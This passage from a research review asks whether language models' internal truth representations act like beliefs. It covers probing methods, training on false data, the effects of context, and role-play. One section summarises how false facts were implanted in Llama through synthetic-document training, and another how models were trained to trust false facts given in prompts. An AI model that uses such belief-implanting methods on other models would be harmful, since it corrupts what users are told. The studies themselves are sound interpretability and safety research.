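This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive to detect falsehood is therefore small when falsehoods are rare, but not zero.

Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the kind of network used in language models, on 512 subjects and 512 attributes, with 99% of the examples true (ρ = 0.99). It memorised the right attributes within 1,000 batches of examples, but it then predicted them confidently even after a false pair. A linear classifier could not separate true from false examples by the network's activations until about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network stopped confidently predicting the right attribute after a false pair. The separation appeared later when 99.9% of the examples were true, and never appeared when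 all of them were.

They also worked out how a network of this kind can compute the distinction:

1. When it reads a subject, it retrieves the attribute it has memorised for that subject.
2. It combines this with the attribute in the text, giving the two opposite signs. If they match, they largely cancel out, and if they don't, both remain.
3. The activation is therefore a shorter vector after a true pair than after a false one.
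4. A normalisation step then rescales every vector to a standard length. This enlarges whatever else a short vector contains, including the prediction for the next subject, so the network predicts more confidently after a true pair.

Before the normalisation step, a linear classifier can't separate the true examples from the false ones. After it, the classifier can.

Small transformers trained on simple English sentences went through the same two phases. In Llama 3 8B, a full-sized language model, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a statement's correct ending was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. When they shifted the model's activations from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones, the correct ending became more probable again. The truth direction therefore affects what the model writes. They say the process they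 describe is probably only one of the ways such an encoding can arise.

In the artificial language, however, the "true" attribute is the one that usually accompanies a subject in training. If most examples had paired France with Rome, the network would have encoded "Rome" as true in the same way. The encoding registers whether a statement agrees with what the network has memorised. The network uses it to infer what sort of text it is processing, so after one falsehood it predicts another. Its predictions change to fit the text, but the right attributes stay in its weights, much as the planner still believes that the bridge is open while she reasons about a closure.

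### When true and false answers are equally common

One can test whether training favours truth over frequency by making true and false statements equally frequent in the training data. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

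Researchers usually measure a preference by checking whether the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than one particular wrong answer. This is misleading because the correct answer can win every such comparison even when the mistakes together are just as probable. For example, if a mistake can take four forms, a model that merely copies the frequencies in its training text might give the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each mistake 0.125. Krestnikov instead divided the probability of the correct answer by the total for the correct answer and every possible mistake, which gives this model a score of 50%.

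When the mistakes were random, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, while smaller models scored below 50%, partly because they assigned probability to answers that never occurred in training. When the mistakes all followed one consistent false rule, models of every size scored between 43.5% and 48.8%. They fell short of 50% mostly because the wrong answers were slightly shorter. With one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem, the correct answer came out ahead, at 55.6%. Krestnikov has no explanation for this exception.

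When true and false statements were equally frequent in the training data, training gave truth a small advantage over random errors and usually none over errors that followed a consistent rule. A model could respond to evidence and still show this result, since someone who knew no arithmetic and had only two equally consistent textbooks would also struggle to tell which was right. But widespread myths are closer to a consistent false rule than to random errors, so a model can't be expected to filter them out just by learning to predict text.

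### Implanting false facts

A harder case is a model that has learned the truth and is then trained on falsehoods. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible, such as that a golfer had turned down a move to a rival league, and others were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, another model wrote 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, as if the claim were true. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture. For comparison, they also tried putting the claim in a persuasive prompt and editing Llama's weights directly.

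They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

- **Generality.** The model does tasks that depend on the claim indirectly. If it has learned that cakes bake at 450°F and not 350°F, it might use the higher figure when programming a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintenance.
- **Robustness.** The model hears that its recent training was false and that it should say what it actually believes. In another test, a second model argues against the claim over four turns.
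- **Internal representation.** Truth probes classify statements of the claim.

Prompting and training on documents both passed the tests of generality, except on the most absurd claims, while direct editing mostly failed them. Only the claims implanted by training held up well under challenge. Longer reasoning made little difference, and the model changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

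Asking the model what it actually believed removed most of the effect of the prompt but little of the effect of training. This difference resembles the one between a supposition and a belief, because people set aside a supposition when asked what they actually believe.

Ordinary truth probes did not reveal this difference, since they usually classified the false claim as true and the original fact as false after either method. Slocum and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on a smaller model, in which they had implanted 20 false and 20 true claims. They searched its activations for any direction that separated false statements from true ones, including on a subject left out of the fitting. Such probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about plausible earlier events. A probe's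 success does not show that the model disbelieves the claim, because the artificial documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on that.

The robustness test fits poorly with a definition of belief as a state that responds to evidence. A model that defends the 450°F claim through four turns of good counter-arguments scores highly, but so would a patient who defends the Capgras delusion. The test does show that the claim is more than a temporary pretence. Finding out whether evidence produced it requires looking at what made the training work.

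### Whether repetition is evidence

The number of documents repeating a false claim made a large difference. Training typically implanted a claim after between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though absurd claims needed more. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training also predicted how well training would implant it.

A reasonable person might respond in a similar way. Suppose she gives a claim odds of 1 to 999, and each independent document is 1.1 times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. A hundred documents multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800, which raises the probability of the claim to about 93%. With lower initial odds, she would need more documents. But if the documents would appear just as often if the claim were false, even 40,000 of them should not change her opinion.

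Changing the reliability of the documents while keeping their number the same separates the effect of evidence from that of frequency. Slocum and colleagues tried this in several ways and found that it made no difference whether they attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular, although replacing technical language with plain language weakened some of the effects.

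Slocum and colleagues also put a notice at the top of every document, saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. The notices weakened the models' belief only in the absurd claims. When asked directly, the models easily recognised that the documents were false, but training apparently didn't make use of this ability. Warnings had just as little effect on Marsh and Fazio's readers, but those readers had seen each error in passing in a story, whereas here every document was explicitly labelled false.

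An instruction to pretend had a much stronger effect. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that began with a statement that certain claims were false and an instruction to act as if they were true. When they later removed this opening, the model no longer gave the false answers. They suggest that training changed only how the model plays a role. The same instruction was only partly effective when given in documents instead of conversations.

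The notice and the instruction to pretend both say that the claim is false, so they are about equally good evidence against it. The difference was in how the model used the claim during training, so this result doesn't show sensitivity to evidence. A supposition can apparently remain a supposition even when the model is trained on the exercise of supposing it, whereas a plain warning that a text is false often fails to stop the model from learning it.

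### Learning which sources to trust

Other experiments give a source a track record. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model in two stages. In the first stage, the model saw definitions such as "xyz is Cleopatra", along with questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two tags, random strings that served as sources. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the answers, and those with the other never did.

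The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could confirm or contradict them. The model's answers to later questions showed that it still learned more from definitions with the reliable tag. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was stronger in larger models.

The definitions were equally common under both tags, so frequency can't explain the difference. The model had learned how much to learn from each source, which is much closer to regulation by evidence. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a possible mechanism. Even before the second stage, an adjustment that fitted a definition with the reliable tag was more likely to improve the answers to questions about it than one that fitted a definition with the other tag. In their standard setup, a probe of the model's activations couldn't identify which tag had introduced an alias,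 so the model was probably not looking up the source when it answered.

Two results complicate this finding. When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why. In another version of the experiment, where a tag was right for 95% of the aliases, the model relied on the tag more than on the answers it had seen, even for aliases where the two conflicted.

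*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) found a similar effect with two invented news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. The training text also contained descriptions without a source, and these matched one outlet's more often than the other's. The models learned to give the more reliable outlet's answer. Slocum and colleagues may have found no such effect because the famous names in their documents carried prestige, but nothing else in the training text showed that those sources were reliable.

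A track record of this kind measures agreement with other text and does not necessarily favour the truth. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on documents about thousands of claims, most of them false. A short statement of the claim, inside a special tag, preceded each document. They then put new false claims in the tag and asked the model questions. Before this training, the model acted on such a claim without citing the prompt 9% of the time. This rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

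Sutradhar and Roger also used a method that translates a model's activations into the words they make it more likely to produce. In the original model, a false fact in the tag brought up words such as "false" and "incorrect", but in the trained model it brought up no more of them than a true fact did. The trained model was still easier to argue out of a false claim than a model trained on that claim alone. But training on a single false fact damaged a model's ability to tell real people, places and things from fictional ones, while the model trained on thousands of facts largely kept that ability.

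During this training, the tag predicted very well what the next document would say, and the model learned to rely on it even though it was a bad source of information about the world. Training can thus make a model responsive to evidence, but in these experiments the evidence was about how the text would continue. Such training leads to true beliefs only as far as the text is accurate.

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so a false claim stored in them stays there whatever the model reads, just as Sheryl keeps her view about the farmers' market whatever notices she sees. Unlike Sheryl, the model may still answer correctly when its context supplies the evidence, but each new conversation starts from the same weights.

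## Whether a model's truth representations respond to evidence in its context

A conversation changes a model's activations but not its weights. If the model reads that a bridge is closed, a truth probe may give a higher reading for "The bridge is closed". This increase counts as regulation by evidence only if it depends on whether the text gives a reason to think the bridge is closed, because the mere mention of a closure might also raise the reading.

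### Three ways to find a truth direction

The usual probes convert an activation a into a probability of truth, σ(w·a + b), where the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The methods differ in how they choose the direction w.

The simplest method is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of false statements from the average activation of true ones:

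w = mean(a for true statements) − mean(a for false statements).

If true statements average (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2) in two dimensions, w is the difference between these averages, (2, −1). Logistic regression instead chooses w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, by maximising the sum of log p over the true statements and log(1 − p) over the false ones. It can use any feature that helps separate the examples, even an accidental one.

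For both methods, a researcher has to know which statements are true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed a third method, contrast-consistent search, that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true:

1. For each yes-or-no question, write one text that answers "yes" and one that answers "no", and record the activation for each.
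2. Subtract the average "yes" activation from every "yes" activation, and do the same for "no". This removes most of the difference that comes from the words themselves.
3. Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probabilities that the probe gives to the two texts. Choose w and b to minimise the average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
4. Take ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)] as the probability that the answer is "yes".

The first term in the third step is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from achieving this by giving everything a probability of 0.5. The method finds two groups of answers but doesn't determine which group is true, so Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

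Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, Burns and colleagues' probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the probe's accuracy (82.1% before, 83.8% after). The probe's outputs rightly stayed much the same, because wrong answers to other questions were no evidence about the one being asked.

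### What else a probe might detect

A probe can separate true statements from false ones without detecting truth, because other properties may correlate with truth in the examples. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested contrast-consistent search and a set of probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained on labelled statements. The model was LLaMA 30b, according to their short summary, *Still no lie detector for LLMs*. Azaria and Mitchell's data contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but not "Penguins cannot fly". Herrmann and Levinstein later reported that adding negations to a set of common facts reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

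Anyone who believes that penguins can't fly also disbelieves that they can. A probe that doesn't give these two claims opposite labels is probably detecting something about the wording. Adding negations to the training data would fix this problem, but Herrmann and Levinstein point out that researchers can label only settled facts, which are also widely believed and easy to look up. A probe might be detecting either of those properties instead of truth.

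Contrast-consistent search has a further weakness. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can score perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question contains the letter k. If the probe gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to questions with the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 to the rest, the two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both penalties vanish. A perfect score is therefore no evidence that the probe tracks truth.

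The proof shows that such probes can exist, but not that training produces them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews and running the prompts through Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Methods that used no labels then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the probes detected the added word instead.

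In a more realistic version, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies and gave her opinion of the review, positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes now tracked Alice's opinion. The activations still distinguished positive reviews from negative ones, but less prominently. Experiments on testimony could run into the same problem. If a neighbour says that the bridge is closed and a probe's reading goes up, the probe may have detected what the neighbour thinks, whether or not the model accepts it.

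Labels would rule out "Banana", since the word has no connection with the right answers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) responds differently to the problem with negation, proposing that whether a probe generalises may depend more on the language model than on the probe. The paper trains probes on affirmative statements and tests them on negated ones on the same topics, in models from Llama-2-7B to the much stronger Llama-3.1-70B. However, it counts any result better than chance as a success, and a probe would have to be much more reliable than that to measure belief.

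### Statements that are neither true nor false

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, agree that the usual probes are unreliable. They blame three assumptions: that truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line, that the model's knowledge matches the researchers' labels, and that a probe need only examine the last word or punctuation mark of a statement, as probes usually do.

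Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither" on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, then combined them into a three-way probe. For the "neither" category, they invented places, medicines and words, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Two-way probes often confidently labelled such sentences true or false, while the three-way probe classified statements better overall and transferred better to new subjects. Its directions for truth and falsehood were not opposites. Pushing activations along its truth direction had nearly three times as large an effect on what the models wrote as pushing them along the difference of means (0.44 against 0.16 on a standardised scale).

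A driver who has heard nothing about a bridge doesn't believe that it is closed, and she may not believe that it is open either. A model tested on an invented town starts in much the same position, and a two-way probe has no separate reading for that state. With a three-way probe, an experimenter could see whether a report moved the reading from "neither" to "true". It isn't yet clear that "neither" means a lack of opinion, because the probe may be detecting unfamiliar names. A better check would use familiar words in a statement nobody can assess, such as "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested only isolated statements, with no context that could serve as evidence.

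### Premises and hypotheses

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, varied the context by giving a model a premise before a hypothesis, and measured how the premise changed a probe's reading for the hypothesis.

One set of items came from EntailmentBank, a collection of school science questions. A question might be whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. The hypothesis that the answer is "December" follows from these premises, and the hypothesis that it is "June" contradicts them. The other set, SNLI, consists of descriptions of photographs that the model can't see. For example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" entails the hypothesis "The children are wet."

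Schouten and colleagues defined the premise effect as

p(h; q⁺) − p(h),

where p(h) is the reading for the hypothesis alone and p(h; q⁺) is the reading after the prompt has called the premise correct. The effect should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if it contradicts it. They then measured four kinds of inconsistency, each as a multiple of the premise effect:

- **Corrupted premise.** The reading changes when random characters replace the premise.
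- **Unrelated premise.** The reading changes after a premise about something else.
- **Denied premise, taken at face value.** The prompt calls the premise incorrect, but the reading still moves in the direction in which the affirmed premise moved it.
- **Denied premise, judged independently.** The reading differs depending on whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise. This is an error only if the model relies on its own opinion of the premise and ignores what the prompt says about it.

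No model can avoid both of the errors about denied premises, because avoiding them requires opposite policies. If the prompt denies that New York is in the northern hemisphere, a model that trusts the prompt should treat the premise as false, while one that trusts its own knowledge should go on treating it as true.

The table gives average readings for Llama2-7b from logistic probes, some trained on hypotheses alone and some on hypotheses with affirmed premises. Without any premise, the average was about 0.50 in every case.

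| Items and training | Entailed, premise affirmed | Entailed, premise denied | Contradicted, premise affirmed | Contradicted, premise denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, trained without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Science, trained with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Photographs, trained without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Photographs, trained with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

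The top row is good evidence that the truth direction responds to context. The probe was trained without premises, yet adding them shifted its readings of the hypotheses substantially and in the right directions. Schouten and colleagues also found no layer where a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises, so the model doesn't seem to have a separate truth representation that is independent of context.

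The denied premises are harder to interpret. In the science items, they moved the readings in the same direction as affirmed premises did, but less far. This could be reasonable, since the model may have learned in training that New York is in the northern hemisphere and partly discount the denial. But it has no information about the photographs beyond the prompt. A person told that "Four children are playing in some water" is the *wrong* description of a picture has no reason to expect the picture to show wet children. Yet the reading was about as high when the prompt denied the description as when it affirmed it, and the difference of means gave the same result (0.61 denied, 0.60 affirmed).

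A known flaw in the photograph items is that the wording of a hypothesis often reveals whether it is entailed or contradicted. Some of the gap between 0.67 and 0.31 may therefore have appeared even without a premise. The flaw doesn't explain why denying the description changed the readings for the same hypotheses so little. In these items, the reading seems to depend more on what the context mentions than on what it asserts.

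Irrelevant text also had a large effect. For the logistic probe in the top row, a corrupted premise changed the reading 1.04 times as much as the real premise did, and an unrelated premise 0.90 times as much. These scores measure only the size of a change, so real premises could still push readings in the right direction while irrelevant ones push them at random. Even so, a shift in a single reading is weak evidence that the model has responded to the premise's content. Training the probe with premises roughly halved both scores.

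This result is compatible with the finding by Burns and colleagues that wrong answers to other questions left their probe's accuracy intact. They measured accuracy rather than the size of the probe's readings, and a reading can drop from 0.9 to 0.6 without affecting accuracy because it is still above 0.5.

### Moving a premise along the direction

A premise might change the reading for a hypothesis without acting through the truth direction. To test this in Llama2-13b, Schouten and colleagues kept the text the same but shifted the activations for an affirmed premise along the truth direction towards "false", then measured the hypothesis along the same direction. Entailed hypotheses became less probable and contradicted ones more probable, as they should. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

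The position of the premise therefore helps determine the position of the hypothesis. Beliefs combine this way in inference, and functional accounts treat that as part of what makes them beliefs, but suppositions combine this way too. A planner who supposes that the bridge is closed would become less confident of a traffic jam if someone weakened her supposition.

Schouten and colleagues also compared OLMo-7B with a version trained further to follow instructions. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version's readings depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Such training may make a model more likely to represent as true what it has been told, even when that conflicts with its own knowledge. This comes from a single pair of models, but the result is plausible because users would find it tiresome if a chatbot disputed the details of every request.

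The prompt called the premises correct or incorrect without giving a source, so the experiment can't distinguish a model that weighs evidence from one that accepts whatever it reads. Llama 2 and the first OLMo are also old models, from 2023 and early 2024. In Llama 3.3 70B, a later and larger model, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes usually classified a false claim as true after a persuasive prompt. Truth representations evidently still respond to context in the newer model, but it remains unclear whether they respond to evidence.

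### Answers that change without evidence

Later experiments have mostly studied models' answers. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then put 100 other statements before the question. Some were about well-known fiction, such as the location of Bikini Bottom, and others were about places the researchers had made up.

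After the made-up places, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements about cities that it had accepted before (51% or 53%, depending on how the researchers constructed the names). After the fictional places, it stopped accepting 27%. Sentences about Norminsk, which doesn't exist, are no evidence about where Surat is. The models may have inferred that the context described an invented world and answered accordingly, much as the models that Ravfogel and colleagues studied expected more false statements after reading some. Switches from "true" to "neither" were also counted, so not every model that stopped accepting a statement had started to classify it as false.

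Dies and colleagues also tested the models' internal representations, but without changing the context. They retrained the probe with the invented statements labelled as true and checked whether it still classified the real facts correctly. The changes were much smaller than those in the models' answers. In every subject, fewer than 8% of true statements were no longer classified as true. This shows that the boundary between true and other statements hardly depends on the labels for invented ones. It doesn't show how the activations for "Surat is in India" change when a model has just read about Norminsk, so it doesn't establish that the models went on believing the facts while their answers wavered.

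Longer and more natural contexts also change answers. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models about moral dilemmas, risky requests and political issues before and after a conversation or a reading task. After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Reading up to 80,000 words by political writers and historical figures changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers and 13.5% of GPT-5's. Only 1.7% of GPT-5's answers changed when it did its own web research, perhaps because research agents keep only short excerpts and summaries.

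If the models changed their positions because of evidence, facts should have persuaded them much better than other appeals. Facts had a modest advantage with GPT-5, which changed 72.7% of its positions when another model supplied relevant information, compared with 65.7% after appeals to empathy and 60.8% after appeals to values. For DeepSeek V3.1, information was the least effective of the five techniques. The comparison is not quite fair to the models, because many of the questions were moral, and an appeal to values may be a good reason to change position on a moral question.

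Geng and colleagues also replaced the sentences most relevant to each political question with a note that the text had been removed. Even without the 200 most relevant sentences, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading conservative texts. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than specific information. But Grok 4 also changed its position in 90% of cases when it read only those 200 sentences. Since either part of the text was enough, this result doesn't show which part caused the changes when the model read the full texts.

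The models also changed which tools they chose for practical tasks, and these choices kept changing in later rounds of conversation, after their stated positions had mostly settled. Effects beyond a model's stated answers are one sign that it is learning rather than supposing. However, the models made all these choices straight after the reading or debate, and nobody told them to set the material aside.

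### Supporting, conflicting and unreliable evidence

In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) varied the quality of the evidence directly. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with different kinds of supporting text and asked for an answer and a confidence level. These models are also old, and the study measured only their outputs.

Good evidence raised GPT-3.5's average confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.94 and its accuracy from 67% to 84%, as it should. A passage that belonged to another science question should have had no effect, but it reduced confidence to 0.71 and accuracy to 53%. Text from arithmetic, a quite different field, did less harm. Irrelevant material is apparently harder to disregard when it is similar to the question, which fits the large effect of unrelated premises on Schouten and colleagues' probes.

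Kim and colleagues conclude that models handle conflicting evidence inconsistently, because such evidence often failed to lower the models' confidence. On arithmetic problems, it raised GPT-3.5's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. But the study measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave, and that answer could change. A pupil who trusts a textbook with faulty working will be confident of the wrong result, but she is still responding to her evidence. To measure whether evidence lowers confidence in a proposition, an experimenter has to ask for the probability of that same proposition before and after presenting the evidence.

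Kim and colleagues are also too harsh about how GPT-3.5 handles what they call coincidental evidence, which is text that gives the right answer based on a guess or a vague memory. With this evidence, the model's accuracy on science questions rose to 85%, as high as with good evidence, but its confidence was slightly lower than with no evidence. They count this as a failure to handle unreliable evidence, but a person with no better information might reasonably adopt someone else's guess and remain unsure of it.

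One comparison, between stronger and weaker evidence for the same right answer, comes closest to testing credibility. The stronger passage might cite an authoritative source or a controlled experiment, and the weaker one an anonymous online post or a casual observation. The models stated significantly more confidence when the evidence was stronger, but the probabilities they assigned to the words of their answers did not reliably show this difference. Accuracy did not always rise with confidence. A language model wrote the passages, so they may have differed in more than the quality of their sources.

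This is better evidence of regulation than anything in the experiments on persuasion or invented places, because merely accepting a text's claims would not produce it. But it concerns only the models' outputs. Schouten and colleagues examined their models' internals but did not attribute the premises to any source. So neither study shows whether a reading along a truth direction rises more for a good source than for a bad one.

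### One belief behind many answers

A model's answers might also be too erratic to come from anything like a belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested this by asking models for 16 different judgments and decisions about each of 500 cases in three subjects. In one subject, the model read a patient's details and had to estimate the probability of chronic kidney disease, decide whether to order a test, and accept or refuse bets on the result. The other two subjects were a party game with hidden roles and forecasts of social science experiments.

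Smolin and Wilder assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lay behind all 16 responses. For each decision, the probability of a "yes" depended on z by the formula

logit Pr(yes) = α + β · logit(z), with β > 0,

where logit(x) is log(x/(1 − x)). A higher z therefore always makes "yes" more likely. They inferred z from some of the responses and used it to predict the others.

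This worked well for the most capable models. Smolin and Wilder's predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the best models for a probability gave over 90% of the full method's predictive power. Framing also had little effect on the strongest models. For example, a bet that wins four points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise is worth taking when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. The strongest models treated this bet much like an instruction to order a test above 20%, whereas weaker models were often more reluctant to bet.

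One inferred state predicts many kinds of decision, which supports the functional view that something in these models plays part of the role of belief. But this doesn't distinguish belief from supposition, because all 16 prompts about a patient included the same details, and a model that only supposed the patient existed would answer just as coherently. Similarly, a planner's answers about the ring road, the ferry and the ambulances would fit together even if she were working out the effects of an imaginary closure.

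In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times and sampled several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers to the same case. The patient's details stayed the same, so copies of one model reached different opinions without any new evidence. People also do this when they think a problem through twice.

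An experimenter could extend the method by adding a laboratory result to the patient's record, varying the laboratory's stated error rate, and checking whether z moved further when that rate was lower. She could also compare these changes in z with those that occur when the model is only told to suppose that the result is positive.

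## Whether a model's truth representations stay fixed under pretence

If a truth probe measures something like belief, its readings should not change while a language model pretends. Researchers can test this by having the model play a game or take the role of a character or storyteller. Two studies from 2026 did this and got results that seem to conflict. In one, the readings reversed within a few exchanges, while in the other they barely moved, although the model played its characters convincingly.

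### Opposite day

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues worked mainly with Google's language model Gemma 3 27B. They prepared yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", with "yes" correct as often as "no". They gave the model each question with both answers in turn, recorded the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", and fitted a logistic regression to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Supplying both answers let them see how the model represents an answer it would not normally give.

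They summarised the results with a margin. For a question q with correct answer a⁺ and incorrect answer a⁻, let φ be the score along the fitted direction, before its conversion into a probability. Then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

where the sum runs over all the questions. If "No" scores 3 on the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the two scores change places, it adds −5. A negative margin means that the direction now marks the false answers as the factual ones.

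In the first test, a user tells the model that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with false answers follow. On science questions not used in the fitting, the margin shrank sharply after the instruction and became negative after the examples. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Qwen3 14B, a model from another company, showed the same reversals.

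People who play opposite day don't come to believe that sound travels through a vacuum. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction they had fitted to the model's activations tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is usually the true one because training rewards factual answers. They therefore refitted it on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, counting the factual answer as correct in both cases. Such a direction exists, so the activations still distinguish true answers from false ones during the game. But its stability is partly built in, because the researchers chose it to work during opposite day, and it might not work under other kinds of pretence.

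### Role-play and stories

Lampinen and colleagues next tried the refitted direction on two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier publication, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a chatbot explains the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but the researchers replayed both to it as if the chatbot's replies were its own.

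After the replay, the margin for general science questions was roughly what it had been before. For questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), it became negative. The same thing happened when the researchers held the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way, as these accuracy figures show:

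| Questions | No context | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The second row doesn't quite fit a split between the conversation's topic and everything else. "Are you a large language model?" has nothing to do with chakras, yet accuracy on questions like it fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the chatbot called itself a god. A character who claims to be a god would presumably answer such questions differently, but might well agree with everyone else about sound in space.

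A further experiment by Lampinen and colleagues is evidence against the idea that the conversations simply persuaded the model. They used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, one on each side. After a few turns, the readings swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Someone weighing the arguments would not change her mind every time the speaker changed, because she would still remember what the other side had said.

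Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the readings follow the role the model is playing and do not show a more fundamental change in its knowledge or beliefs. They take the idea from Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023). *Role Play with Large Language Models* recommends describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can use everyday psychological words about it without crediting the model with human characteristics it lacks.

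Explicit fiction changed the readings far less than the conversations did. When the user asked for a science-fiction story, the model's story about a civilisation inside the sun changed them very little. A story about a language model that becomes conscious, and has the same name as the model under test, changed them somewhat more. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model adapts less when the pretence is explicit.

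The two set-ups also differ in when the user asked the test questions. In the story set-up, the user asked them after the story had ended, but in the role-play set-up, the user put them to the character while the role-play was still going on. In the terms of the bridge test, the role-play had not been discharged. The closest thing to ending it was an extra exchange at the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything wrong with its replies, and the model criticises them. This moved the readings a good way back towards the factual answers, but the margin did not become clearly positive again. A supposition should disappear completely when its purpose is over, but this exchange doesn't isolate the effect of ending the pretence, because it also gave the model reasons to reject its earlier claims and a new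 role as critic.

The readings changed more in larger models. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed somewhat weaker reversals than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may just be worse at following a long conversation. Even so, the trend gives no reason to expect the readings to stay fixed in more capable models.

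They also tested whether a direction has the same effect on Gemma's answers in different contexts. They fitted a direction at the token before the answer and pushed the activations along it. With no context, this made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to the questions about chakras, but after the chakras conversation it made "yes" less likely. After the consciousness conversation, the push had much the same effect as with no context. The main experiments used different directions and read the activations only after an answer was in place, so they don't show that the reversed readings caused Gemma's answers.

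### Historical personas

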